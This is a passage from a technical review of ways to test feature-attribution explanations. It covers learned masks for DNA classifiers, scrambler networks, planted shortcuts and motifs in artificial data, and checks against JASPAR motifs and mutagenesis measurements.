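Stalder and colleagues point out that a mask that shows the whole sequence would satisfy both terms, because its complement is blank. (Berman and colleagues say the entropy term favours a mask that hides everything, but the formula has the opposite effect.) Only the area term trains the Explainer to hide anything. It adds up the average values of m and n, plus a penalty if the mask for the correct class covers less than a chosen minimum share of the sequence or more than a chosen maximum.

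The total variation term produces the segments. For a sequence of Z tokens, with v standing for either mask, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{tv} = V(m) + V(n), \qquad V(v) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{j=2}^{Z} |v_j - v_{j-1}|$$

In a mask of 250 tokens, each jump between 0 and 1 adds 1/250, or 0.004, to the penalty. Three shown segments in the middle of a sequence require six jumps and add 0.024, whereas a mask that alternates between showing and hiding tokens adds almost 1. The penalty therefore produces the unbroken segments, which would appear even if the classifier relied on scattered tokens.

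The classification term uses the true label rather than the classifier's own prediction, because Stalder and colleagues assumed that the classifier is rarely wrong on its training data. This assumption is riskier for genera, where the DNA classifier is only about 72% accurate on new sequences. When the classifier is wrong, a mask trained towards the true label may not show what caused the error.

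### Accuracy on the shown and hidden parts

The table gives Berman and colleagues' results as balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. The last row adds the chance level, one divided by the number of classes, which is the balanced accuracy expected from guessing without looking at the sequence. In a rounded mask, every value is rounded to 0 or 1. For the separate segments, Berman and colleagues cut the sequence wherever the rounded mask changed, classified each piece by itself and averaged the results.

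| Input to the classifier | Superkingdom | Phylum | Genus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sequence | 99.05% | 97.39% | 71.67% |
| Mask | 98.39% | 95.51% | 69.88% |
| Inverted mask | 46.70% | 28.21% | 5.71% |
| Rounded mask | 76.42% | 52.6% | 40.86% |
| Inverted rounded mask | 44.85% | 26.20% | 4.92% |
| Shown segments, separately | 69.98% | 49.92% | 36.32% |
| Hidden segments, separately | 47.13% | 31.68% | 9.58% |
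| Chance | 25% | 1.82% | 0.05% |

In every version of the test, the classifier does far better on the shown part than on the hidden part. With the original masks, it loses less than two percentage points at each level. Berman and colleagues conclude that the masks expose the relevant information and hide the rest.

The hidden parts are still quite informative. With the inverted mask, accuracy is nearly twice chance for superkingdoms, about 15 times chance for phyla and over 100 times chance for genera. The entropy term was meant to reduce these accuracies to chance. Perhaps no mask of this kind could do so, because organisms differ in the overall composition of their DNA as well as in particular stretches of it. If the evidence is spread along the whole sequence, there may be no small set of important segments.

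The near-perfect results with the original masks also don't establish that the shown tokens are enough for classification, because the classifier still receives a weakened version of most of the "hidden" tokens. The average mask value is 0.73, and the low values rarely get close to zero. Rounding the mask removes the hidden tokens, and superkingdom accuracy falls from 98.39% to 76.42%. Either the classifier was using the weakened tokens, or the gaps reduce its accuracy because its training data had none. Testing the segments separately avoids the gaps, and accuracy on the hidden part then rises at all three levels, almost doubling for genera.

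A more basic problem is that the masks show about twice as much of the sequence as they hide, and a longer piece of DNA would normally be easier to classify wherever it came from. Berman and colleagues report that 67.28% of the mask values exceed 0.5, as evidence that the masks don't simply expose everything. A rounded mask therefore shows about 168 of the 250 tokens on average and hides about 82. Genus accuracy is 4.9% with about 82 tokens visible, 40.9% with about 168 and 71.7% with all 250. These points lie close to a straight line, so the genus results are roughly what we would see if accuracy depended only on the number of visible tokens. Classifying the segments separately doesn't solve this, since the shown segments average 51 tokens and the hidden ones, by a rough calculation from the same figures, between 18 and 35.

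The segments are also long for an explanation. A typical sequence has three or four shown segments, and 51 tokens is about 300 nucleotides, while the GATA motif is six nucleotides long. A biologist trying to find which feature the classifier used would still have to do most of the searching.

### The comparison with LIME

Berman and colleagues argue that LIME is too slow for this task and that its output is hard to interpret. LIME averaged 26 seconds per sequence at each of the three levels, or about three months for the whole test set without parallel computing. The Explainer took 15 hours and 40 minutes to train and then masked the whole test set in 20 minutes, which is a real advantage for anyone with 100,000 sequences to explain.

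The only evidence on quality is one pictured example, in which the tokens that LIME marked as important are scattered along the sequence. The total variation term guarantees that the learned masks look tidier, and Berman and colleagues did not test whether people understood them better. They also did not measure the classifier's accuracy on the tokens that LIME selected. A sample of the test set would have been enough for this. At 26 seconds per run, LIME would have taken about 22 hours to explain 1,000 sequences at all three levels, not much longer than it took to train the Explainer.

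### Controls that would close the gaps

The most important missing control is a mask with the same number and lengths of shown segments, placed at random. If the classifier did nearly as well with these masks, the learned masks would be little better than chance at identifying important segments. A stricter control would give each sequence the mask that the Explainer made for a different sequence. This would also preserve the masks' positional bias. Their values are higher in some parts of the sequence than in others, which Berman and colleagues think is probably due to preprocessing.

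One could equalise length directly by comparing, for example, the 40-token stretch that has the highest average mask value with the one that has the lowest. Averaging LIME's scores over stretches of the same length would let LIME be compared in the same way, and would remove the disadvantage of its scores being scattered.

Two further changes would tie the results more closely to the classifier. One is to count how often the masked prediction matches the original prediction, as well as how often it matches the true label. The other is to choose each test mask by the classifier's prediction, since the Explainer produces a mask for every class. Berman and colleagues do not state whether they did this or chose by the true label. If they used the true label, the mask itself might contain information about that label.

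Stalder and colleagues ran a useful control on images by applying the mask for the wrong class. For photographs containing a car, the classifier gave "car" an average probability of 70.5% without a mask and 62.9% with the car mask. With the masks for bottle, cat, dog or person, the probability fell to about 7%, close to the 5% expected from an even spread over 20 classes. They also tested masks trained with an older loss function. The probability of "car" was higher with the older car mask, at 67.0%, but it was still between 32% and 54% with the wrong masks. The older masks were larger, and without the wrong-class test their higher score would have looked like success. Berman and colleagues could run the same test on DNA without any new training.

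Comparing learned masks with trivial ones is also informative. Stalder and colleagues measured how well masks matched hand-drawn outlines of the objects, and they included masks that hid everything or showed everything. Because most of each picture is background, hiding the entire image matched the outlines at 70.4% of pixels on one of their two datasets, slightly better than their own masks for either classifier.

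### Scrambler networks

Dimming is not the only way to hide part of a token. In 2022, Linder, La Fleur and colleagues, in *Interpreting Neural Networks for Biological Sequences by Learning Stochastic Masks*, introduced scrambler networks, which hide a letter by making it random. The network assigns each position i an importance score S_i, and the letter at that position is then drawn from the distribution

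$$\hat{x}_i = \mathrm{softmax}(\log b_i + S_i\, x_i)$$

where x_i is the one-hot vector of the original letter and b_i contains the usual frequencies of the letters at that position. If the four nucleotides are equally common, the original letter survives with a probability of 25% when S_i is 0, 71% when it is 2 and 98% when it is 5. The model being explained always receives a sequence of real letters, so there are no blanks or dimmed tokens.

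A scrambler can learn inclusion, which keeps as little of the sequence as possible while preserving the prediction, or occlusion, which randomises as little as possible while changing the prediction as much as it can. Inclusion corresponds to sufficiency and occlusion to comprehensiveness. For the model that needs at least one of a motif's two copies, inclusion marks one copy and occlusion marks both. For the model that needs both copies, inclusion marks both and occlusion marks one.

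Linder and colleagues tested the scrambler on APARENT, a network that predicts where a cell will cut an RNA molecule and add a tail of A's. They kept the 5% of letters that each explanation method ranked highest, about 10 out of 206, and replaced the rest with random letters. The letters ranked highest by the scrambler reproduced APARENT's predictions better than those from any competing method, with a median Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.32. Every method kept the same number of letters, so that number can't explain the result, but the scrambler was trained to do almost exactly what the test measures.

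A check with a second model is less circular. Linder and colleagues gave the same selected letters to DeeReCT-APA, a network that other researchers had trained on mouse data. The rank correlation between its original predictions and those from the selected letters was 0.67 for the scrambler, 0.66 for integrated gradients and 0.65 for DeepLIFT, so the scrambler's lead almost disappeared. A deeper scrambler reproduced APARENT's predictions even better, at 0.28, but its correlation on DeeReCT-APA was only 0.65.

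For a network that predicts whether two proteins bind, the scrambler explained the dataset with about 70 times fewer runs of the network than the sufficient input subsets method needed, and the explanations were of comparable quality.

Linder and colleagues also expected the important features to be short motifs, so they added a fixed filter that blurs the importance scores across neighbouring positions. Without the filter, the occlusion scrambler changed APARENT's predictions more, but it did so by targeting scattered T's, which they describe as exploiting the T's at the expense of biologically relevant motifs. Yet if randomising scattered T's changes the output most, APARENT is sensitive to them, and the filter leaves this out of the explanation. The main drawback of requiring segments is that the explanation may become easier to recognise but less faithful.

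Fixing the size of a mask in advance causes another kind of error. Linder and colleagues trained the scrambler to keep a certain average amount of information per sequence. In one messenger RNA with fewer important letters than most, it marked ATGA, although only the start signal ATG mattered. A short extra optimisation for that sequence removed the final A. The minimum area in the loss of Berman and colleagues could have a similar effect on sequences with few important positions.

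#### Explaining the effect of a mutation

Researchers can also use masks more narrowly, to explain why a model makes different predictions for two almost identical sequences. Linder, Koplik and colleagues (2022) did this for APARENT's successor in *Deciphering the impact of genetic variation on human polyadenylation using APARENT2*. For each mutation, they searched for a small set of positions that reproduced the predicted difference when copied from the normal and mutated sequences into neutral backgrounds.

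One mutation in the LDHA gene creates the motif TGTA. The model predicted a log odds ratio of 1.36 for this mutation, while the median for mutations that create the motif was 0.17. The mask also highlighted a T-rich stretch further along, which suggested that the two features reinforce each other. Existing laboratory measurements supported this. Mutations that created TGTA had larger effects when such a stretch was present (p = 0.005), but other mutations did not (p = 0.27). The mask therefore led to a specific, testable hypothesis, though the researchers chose this example to present.

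### Masking while the classifier is still learning

*AttnGen* (Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi, 2026) masks tokens during training, whereas the methods above explain a finished classifier. The aim is for the classifier to learn to rely on fewer positions. The classifier distinguishes human from worm DNA in sequences of 200 nucleotides. At each training step, the method hides the positions with the lowest importance scores and penalises the classifier if its prediction changes.

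Hiding 10% of positions gave 96.73% accuracy, compared with 95.83% for ordinary training. Accuracy was 95.55% when half the positions were hidden and 79.81% when three quarters were. Unlike Berman and colleagues, Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi report a random control, in which hiding a randomly chosen 10% of positions gave 95.88%. The learned scores therefore seem to help, but by less than one percentage point, and all the runs used a single random seed.

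It is also unclear what the scores measure. The importance of a position is the average of the 128 numbers in its nucleotide's embedding. As described, this average depends only on which letter is there, so every A in a sequence has the same score, and the scores cannot distinguish a motif from its surroundings. The test of faithfulness doesn't show what the scores measure, because it ranks positions by gradient instead. Removing the ten positions with the largest gradients lowered accuracy from 96.9% to 82.4% on 3,000 sequences, but Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi don't report the accuracy after removing ten at random.

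### Segments and tokens at equal length

The fairest comparison of segments with single tokens comes from text. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) compared explanations made of single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of spans (segments of text). They built each kind with each of three methods (Shapley values, attention and integrated gradients) for two models and two datasets, giving 12 comparisons. The tasks were checking a claim against evidence and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

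A pair of spans contains more words than a pair of tokens, so comparing the top-ranked item of each kind would favour spans. Sun and colleagues instead counted the distinct tokens in the top-ranked span pairs for each text and used each of the other explanations to mark the same number of tokens. They then recorded how often the predicted class changed when they removed the marked tokens, and how often it stayed the same when they kept only those tokens.

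When the marked tokens were removed, single tokens did best in seven of the 12 comparisons, pairs of tokens in five, and spans in none. When only the marked tokens remained, spans did best in seven comparisons and single tokens in three. Sun and colleagues attribute both results to the extra words in a span. Those words make the remaining text more coherent, but many of them contribute nothing to the prediction, so they use up part of the allowance in the removal test.

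Spans also agreed better with human annotations than single tokens did, and in nine of the 12 comparisons they helped a second network predict the model's output more accurately. Segments are therefore a poor choice for finding everything that a prediction depends on, but a better one for finding a passage that is enough to produce it.

Even this second advantage is uncertain. On the claim-checking task, when only the marked tokens remained, spans did not reliably beat randomly chosen tokens, while single tokens beat them consistently. The random baseline also used scattered tokens rather than spans. A comparison with random spans of the same length would have shown how much of the spans' success came from choosing the right passage and how much came from leaving the model with readable phrases.

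## Planting the answer in artificial data

Researchers can't find out which tokens an ordinary model relied on, but they can build artificial data for which they know the answer. They add a feature to the input that determines the label, train a model on this data and check that it predicts the label. If nothing else in the input predicts the label, the model must have used the planted feature. Researchers can then score an explanation of that model by counting how many of the planted tokens it marks as important.

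The main advantage of this approach is that an explanation is clearly wrong if it leaves out the one token that determines the label. A comprehensiveness of 0.19, by contrast, means little without other scores to compare it with. Like masking, the test involves no human opinion, but it can score an explanation without running the model on partly masked inputs. The test is also easy, so a method that can't find a single conspicuous token in a 20-word review is unlikely to do better when the evidence is subtle.

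### Shortcuts in text

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted shortcuts in training data. A shortcut is a simple rule that a model can learn from its training data but that would not hold elsewhere. Real models learn shortcuts too. The paper cites earlier findings that film-review classifiers largely ignore the rest of the text when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10".

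They added special tokens, here written #0 and #1, to short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They used three rules:

- **Single token:** #0 means class 0, and #1 means class 1.
- **Token in context:** #0 and #1 have these meanings only if another special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both #0 and #1 are present, and whichever comes first gives the class.

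To create each new example, they copied a real text, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the label according to the rule. These examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token rules, they also inserted one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that a single token would not reliably indicate the label.

Two checks supported the claim that the models used the shortcuts. On test sets in which every text contained a shortcut, the models trained on the mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate. Models with the same architecture trained only on the original data scored 50%, so the rest of the text did not help predict the labels.

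The main measure is precision among the top k tokens, where k is the number of planted tokens. If D is the test set, G(x) the planted tokens in text x and top_k(x) the k tokens that the explanation ranks highest,

$$\mathrm{precision@}k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(x)\cap G(x)|}{k}$$

Precision and recall are equal here because the explanation marks exactly as many tokens as were planted. The table gives the results for the short film reviews, where a random ranking would score between about 0.05 and 0.10. The LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text one token at a time, here in both directions.

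| Method | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: ordered | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient vector | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The best method for one network can be a poor choice for the other. The length of the gradient vector, which some researchers had dismissed because it can't be negative, is almost perfect on BERT but finds only about half the planted tokens on the LSTM when the rule involves two tokens. Gradient times input does well on the LSTM but badly on BERT.

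Small decisions within a method matter as much as the choice of method. Each token has a gradient with hundreds of components, which must be reduced to one score. Averaging the components instead of taking the vector's length cuts precision for BERT on the single-token rule from 0.99 to about 0.4, probably because positive and negative components cancel. For integrated gradients on BERT, changing the baseline from mask tokens to padding tokens cuts precision on the ordered pair from 0.71 to 0.14. Results for integrated gradients are therefore hard to interpret without these details. Bastings and colleagues trained each model only once, so some smaller differences may be due to chance.

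### Data with nothing to find

A dataset with no signal can also serve as a control. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) generated sequences of 20 tokens, such as random strings of commas and full stops, and labelled them at random. They trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on 8,000 of these sequences, repeating each training run with ten random seeds. As expected, the models performed at chance level.

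Kamp and colleagues then applied six attribution methods and recorded the top-scoring token in each test sequence. Over many sequences, every position should come top about equally often. They measured the departure from this even spread with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ranges from 0 (no preference) to 1. The plain gradient had the strongest position preference in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. For ModernBERT on commas and full stops, it strongly favoured the start of the sequence, with a distance of 0.66, compared with 0.07 for LIME. The distance for integrated gradients was also lower than the gradient's, at 0.16, but this method gave the top score to full stops more often than to commas.

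Since the data contain no reason for such a preference, it could come from the explanation method or from the network. The network's pre-training and random starting weights may make its output slightly more sensitive to the first token than to the others, and a faithful explanation would reflect this. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that their distance from an even spread mixes the two sources. They blame the methods because six methods gave different preferences on the same networks. This is good evidence that the network's preference isn't the only cause, although methods that measure different things could disagree without any of them being biased.

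The control shows that a top-ranked token need not be important, since some token always ranks first even when all the scores are negligible. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not reveal the gradient's preference. In the dataset where Kamp and colleagues reported them, both were between −0.07 and 0.01 for every method, because masking hardly changes the output of a model that has learned nothing. One could equally call these scores correct, since no token mattered much.

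Kamp and colleagues also ran the test on real text, joining three sentences that each described a cause and presenting them in all six possible orders. The models now classified almost perfectly, and the explanations for BERT slightly favoured the last sentence. Here too, BERT itself may rely more on the last sentence when any of the three would be enough to classify the text.

### Motifs in DNA

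Planting is also common in genomics, as *inMOTIFin* (2025) notes. Researchers generate a copy of a motif from the nucleotide probabilities in JASPAR or a similar database and insert it into a random background sequence. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) used backgrounds of 150 letters, in which the probabilities for each letter depend on the one before it. The paper studies how well models estimate their own uncertainty, but its version of the data without motifs could also serve as a no-signal control for explanations.

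Random backgrounds can contain motifs by accident. Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Network for Regulatory Genomics*, estimate that more than 12% of their 500-letter backgrounds would contain a perfect copy of a six-letter motif such as GATA. Unless researchers filter these out, as Tseng and colleagues did, an explanation loses points for correctly marking an accidental copy.

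#### Correcting the gradient

Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, used planted motifs to test a repair to gradient-based explanations. In one-hot encoding, the four numbers at each position always add up to 1. The training data therefore never show the network what happens when all four rise together, and its response to such a change is arbitrary. The gradient includes this arbitrary response, which appears as noise. The repair is to subtract the average of the four gradient values at each position:

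$$G^{\text{corrected}}_{l,a} = G_{l,a} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{b} G_{l,b}$$

Here G_{l,a} is the gradient for nucleotide a at position l. Suppose the values for A, C, G and T are 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, and the sequence has an A. The uncorrected score of 0.9 makes the A look very important. But judging by the differences between the values, changing it to C, G or T would lower the output by only about 0.2, 0.1 or 0.3. Subtracting the average of the four values, 0.75, gives a corrected score of 0.15, which is three quarters of the average of those three drops. The correction makes the gradient an approximate version of in silico mutagenesis, which doesn't need correcting because it uses only real letters.

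The test data consisted of 20,000 sequences of 200 letters. Positive sequences contained three to five motifs drawn from a pool for five proteins, and negative sequences contained motifs from a much larger pool. Majdandzic and colleagues trained four networks 50 times each, then compared the attributions with the planted positions. The correction consistently improved the match on three measures of similarity and for all four gradient-based methods they tried, including integrated gradients. This result is convincing because the correction follows from the geometry of one-hot encoding and has no settings to tune to the planted motifs. On real data, where they had no planted positions, they used an average over 50 networks as a substitute for ground truth.

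Two of the three scoring measures count every planted position that carries more than 5% of the maximum information as equally important. Some of these positions accept almost any letter, so a faithful explanation should give them low scores, but the measures count those low scores as misses.

#### Noisy scores for TAL and GATA

Tseng and colleagues planted the motifs of two proteins, TAL1 and GATA1, in artificial sequences. Of the positive sequences, 37.5% contained only the TAL1 motif, 37.5% only the GATA1 motif, and 25% both, seven to nine letters apart. They plotted the scores from integrated gradients, a version of DeepLIFT and in silico mutagenesis for the same five sequences. The scores were so noisy that the motifs were hard to locate, and sometimes a motif raised the prediction according to one method but lowered it according to another.

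Tseng and colleagues describe the classifier behind these pictures as nearly perfect, but they report an accuracy of only 83.8% for the standard network on this dataset. A network that is wrong about one sequence in six may have learned the motifs poorly, in which case the noisy scores could be faithful to the network rather than a failure of the explanation methods. Five pictures are also weak evidence, particularly in a paper that proposes a rival architecture designed to be easier to interpret.

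### Whether the model uses everything that was planted

A model can predict the label accurately without using all of the planted signal, or while also using other features. In another experiment, Tseng and colleagues trained a standard network to detect the motif of the protein SPI1, and it reached 88% accuracy. They then built sequences that lacked the motif but contained short strings that strongly activated the network's first layer. Accuracy on these sequences fell to 55%. The network had evidently learned a looser pattern than the motif, so a faithful explanation would sometimes mark letters outside the motif and score lower as a result.

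The problem is worse when a rule has several parts. The motif of the protein REST has two halves, and in Tseng and colleagues' data every positive sequence contains both. Among the negative sequences, a quarter contain only the left half, a quarter contain only the right half, and the rest contain neither. A model that detected only the left half would correctly classify every positive sequence and three quarters of the negative ones. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy would be 87.5%, well above the standard network's 77.1%. An explanation that marked only the left half would be faithful to such a model but would be scored as missing half the answer.

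Lemanczyk, Kock and colleagues (2026), in *BaGGLS*, planted the REST motif in a similar way and trained five small networks. The networks ranked a randomly chosen positive sequence above a randomly chosen negative one 91% of the time. If the negative sequences had the same composition as in Tseng and colleagues' data, the model that detects only the left half would do so 87.5% of the time. Lemanczyk and colleagues matched each sequence against 755 known motifs, averaged the integrated gradients within each match, and fitted a statistical model to identify important motifs and pairs of motifs. The pair formed by the two halves ranked in the top 20 of 1,500 candidates in 82.7% of the tests, while the individual halves ranked there in 68.4% and 76.6%.

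These results are far better than chance, but they provide little evidence of how well integrated gradients works on its own, because a miss could come from the network, the attribution, the motif matching or the statistical model. Lemanczyk and colleagues warn that their method cannot recover anything the network did not learn. A success is also ambiguous, because the locations of the matches alone may reveal which sequences contain both halves. Repeating the analysis with shuffled attribution scores would show how much the attributions contribute.

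The checks by Bastings and colleagues have a similar gap. In the token-in-context rule, a model that ignored the context token and used only #0 or #1 would still get every shortcut example in the test set right. In the ordered-pair rule, a model could do the same using only the first token. Training on ordinary texts with a single special token discourages these partial rules, but neither accuracy check tests whether the model learned them. For the LSTM trained on Wikipedia comments, there is some indirect evidence that the model used the context token. One version of integrated gradients had a precision of 0.95 on the token-in-context rule, which would be very unlikely otherwise. The gradient's precision of 0.54 on the same model is therefore probably due to the method.

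A direct check would be to remove each planted part separately and see whether the prediction changes. This is a masking test, but it avoids the usual problem of giving the model strange inputs, because deleting the special tokens from a synthetic review restores the real review it came from, and replacing a planted motif with random letters leaves an ordinary background. Only the parts whose removal changes the prediction should count as the right answer.

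### More realistic simulations

Real regulatory DNA is more complicated than one motif in a random string. Proteins bind in combinations, motifs have preferred positions, and the same motifs occur in inactive sequences. Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2022), in *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models*, argue that results from simple simulations may not hold for real data, and propose to start from the genome itself:

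1. Collect stretches of DNA that are accessible in one cell type, and others that are accessible only in different cell types, as negatives.
2. Find the motifs that are more common in the positive sequences, and locate every copy of them in both sets.
3. Shuffle each positive sequence in a way that preserves how often each pair of neighbouring letters occurs. This destroys any undiscovered motifs.
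4. Put the known motif copies back in their original positions.
5. Treat the negative sequences in the same way, but use shuffled positive sequences as their backgrounds, so that overall composition doesn't give away the label.

They did this for five cell types and compared 19 versions of six kinds of explanation method. A variant of GradCAM, which had done well on simpler simulated data, did poorly here. GradCAM gives each pattern detector in the network a single weight for the entire sequence, so it probably has trouble distinguishing a short pattern inside a motif from the same pattern in the background. It did even worse on the network with shorter detectors. Integrated gradients sometimes did worse than gradient times input. Prakash and colleagues suspect this is because the blends of real and baseline sequence along the integration path are unlike the sequences the network was trained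 on.

The reversal for GradCAM is good evidence that simple backgrounds can mislead, but the more closely planted data resemble the genome, the less sure we can be that the model used the planted motifs. When motifs occur in both positive and negative sequences, and the label depends on their positions and on which motifs occur together, the model can predict the label without using every copy. Even the better network ranked a random positive sequence above a random negative one only 80% to 85% of the time. Yet the scoring treats every motif position as important. Prakash and colleagues reduced the problem by using only sequences that the network strongly predicted to be positive, but the importance labels are still less certain than in a simple simulation.

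### Whether a ranking carries over

Planting requires training a new model, so the test never applies to the model someone wants to explain. The test's value depends on whether a method that works on planted data also works elsewhere, and the results from Bastings and colleagues are discouraging. On long film reviews, gradient times input scored perfectly for the LSTM with the single-token rule, but only 0.35 with the token-in-context rule.

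Serrano (2024), in *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work*, studied the same problem in existing language models, using sentences in which certain words must have influenced the next one. For example, in "the girl who babysits the children doesn't", the choice of "doesn't" over "don't" depends on "girl". An explanation ranks the preceding tokens by importance, and its score is the fraction of them one has to go through, in that order, before reaching a piece of the known evidence, so lower is better. The table gives the scores for ranking by gradient size, with scores for a random order in brackets.

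| Test sentences | Llama 2 | Mistral | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, artificial sentences | 0.35 (0.53) | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.50 (0.54) |
| Grammar, sentences written by the model | 0.34 (0.44) | 0.21 (0.45) | 0.52 (0.41) |
| Naming the main character of a book | 0.34 (0.21) | 0.26 (0.15) | 0.38 (0.24) |

The artificial grammar sentences are often nonsensical and were far less predictable to the models than sentences the models had generated. Still, the results on both sets support using the gradient for Llama 2 and Mistral but not for OLMo. When the evidence is a book title and the next word is the name of its main character, however, the gradient is worse than a random order for all three models. Gradient times input, the other method that Serrano tested, is no better than random for Llama 2 and Mistral, and about equal to random for OLMo.

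Serrano attributes the change to the kind of knowledge involved, after ruling out sentence length as the main cause. But the explanation methods also had a different task. In the grammar tests, they had to explain why the model gave one form of a verb a higher probability than another. In the book tests, they had to explain the probability of the name itself, which also depends on words such as "protagonist" that make a name likely. The scoring counts it as a mistake when a method marks those words as important, although the model may well have used them.

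A published ranking of explanation methods is a weak guide to a new problem. Someone who suspects that a toxicity classifier relies on certain pairs of words would learn more by planting such pairs in its training data, retraining the same architecture and seeing which methods find them. The suspicion still has to be roughly right, because the test covers only the kind of shortcut they planted.

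## Comparing explanations with known motifs, laboratory measurements and human annotations

Artificial data can test whether a method finds a signal, but most biologists who explain a model want to learn about real genomes. Kurth, Yanez Sarmiento and Renard (2026) remark in *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations of the Transformer-based Genome Language Model DNABERT-2* that in genomics the hypotheses a model suggests are often of more interest than its predictions. A faithful explanation would be little help in forming hypotheses if the model were wrong about the cell. Biologists therefore check explanations against laboratory findings on where proteins bind and which mutations change a gene's activity. If an explanation recovers many known binding sites, they have a reason to test an unfamiliar site in the laboratory.

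Klie, Laub and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive analyses of regulatory sequences with EUGENe*, trained networks to predict the activity of 79,838 plant promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene. For many of the most active promoters, DeepLIFT marked only the TATA box, a motif long known to help start this process. When the researchers inserted a TATA box into 310 promoters, one network's predictions rose by an average of 147%, so that network responded to the motif. But the researchers had set 78 of the networks' first-layer pattern detectors to known plant motifs before training, so the networks did not have to learn the TATA box from scratch.

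### From scores to motifs

An explanation covers one sequence, whereas a motif recurs in many. A common tool for finding the recurring patterns is TF-MoDISco, which Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*, describe in detail. It works in four steps:

1. Add up the scores in a short window that slides along each sequence. Keep the windows whose totals are too large to be noise, judging by shuffled sequences or by a noise curve fitted to the scores.
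2. Widen each window at both ends, and drop any that overlap a higher-scoring one by more than half. The remaining segments are the "seqlets".
3. If the model makes several predictions, such as the binding of several proteins, group the seqlets by which predictions they raise or lower.
4. Within each group, cluster similar seqlets and combine each cluster into a motif.

Clustering requires a measure of how similar two rows of scores are. TF-MoDISco uses the continuous Jaccard similarity:

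$$\mathrm{CJ}(v,w)=\frac{\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(v_i)\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)\,\min(|v_i|,|w_i|)}{\sum_i \max(|v_i|,|w_i|)}$$

Continuous Jaccard similarity equals 1 for identical scores and −1 for exact opposites. Shrikumar and colleagues explain why they chose it using the scores (−1, −1, −2, 4, −1, −1, −1). The row (0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0) matches these scores at one position, and (−1, −1, −2, 0, −1, −1, −1) matches them at six. Pearson correlation is still higher for the first row, at 0.98 against 0.87, because the single large score dominates. Continuous Jaccard similarity is correctly higher for the second row, at 0.64 against 0.36.

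If fewer than 3% of the windows pass the noise threshold, the version that Shrikumar and colleagues describe lowers the threshold by default until 3% do. It can therefore produce seqlets from an explanation that contains only noise, although noise is less likely to form tidy clusters.

The program TOMTOM then searches for the closest known motif, often in JASPAR. *JASPAR 2026* (Ovek Baydar, Rauluseviciute and colleagues, 2025) reports that the core collection now contains 2,633 binding profiles, each with independent support in the literature. Another 1,231 profiles lack such support. A profile treats the positions in a motif as independent, but in real binding sites they sometimes aren't.

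#### Matches by chance

A short pattern will often resemble at least one profile when there are so many to compare. *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* accepted matches with p below 0.01 from the vertebrate section of JASPAR 2024, which had 879 profiles. Without a correction for the number of profiles, a random segment would match up to about nine of them at that threshold. The paper reduced this risk by also requiring a high attribution score and a motif of at least seven letters. Tseng and colleagues instead scored matches on real data with q-values, which account for the number of comparisons. They counted a discovered motif as extraneous if it matched nothing on a list of relevant motifs. They built the list from the top matches of all the methods they compared, keeping those with support in the literature, so a motif that every method missed could not count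 against any of them.

Some evaluations skip motif discovery and measure how much of the attribution falls on known binding sites. They also need a chance level. In a window of 101 letters, a six-letter site covers 6% of the positions and a 20-letter site covers 20%, so an overlap of 0.06 could be chance for a protein with the shorter site but far below chance for one with the longer site. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) found that the chance level varied 3.6-fold across 268 transcription factors, entirely because of the geometry of the motifs. *Position* (2026), which audits explanations for five transcription factors, argues more generally against judging methods by anecdote.

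JASPAR may also become less independent of the explanations it is used to check. Its 2026 release adds a collection of 353 motif patterns for 240 human transcription factors, which Ovek Baydar and colleagues obtained by training 1,259 networks, explaining them with DeepLIFT and running TF-MoDISco on the scores. They validated the patterns by matching them with existing profiles, and acknowledge that this makes the older, manually curated profiles more important. Evaluations of DeepLIFT should exclude the new patterns, which are in a separate collection, because including them would partly test the method against its own output.

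### Measured effects of mutations

A binding site in a database may do nothing in the cell of interest, but laboratories can measure directly whether a letter matters by changing it. In saturation mutagenesis, they make a version of a regulatory sequence for every possible single-letter substitution, and some experiments also delete each letter in turn. A massively parallel reporter assay then tests all the versions together. Each version controls a reporter gene carrying short barcodes, and the amount of RNA with those barcodes indicates how active that version is. This is the laboratory counterpart of in silico mutagenesis. One benchmark, described in *EvoAug*, covers 15 regulatory elements of 187 to 600 letters.

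*ShiftCache* (2026), which presents a faster way to compute the predicted effects of insertions and deletions, compared predicted and measured deletion effects for two human promoters. For 68 positions in the HBG1 promoter, the Pearson correlation was 0.61 and the Spearman correlation was 0.32. For 59 positions in the LDLR promoter, the Pearson correlation was 0.64 and the Spearman correlation was 0.29. Spearman correlation uses only ranks, so the gap suggests that the model predicted a few large effects well but ordered the many small ones poorly.

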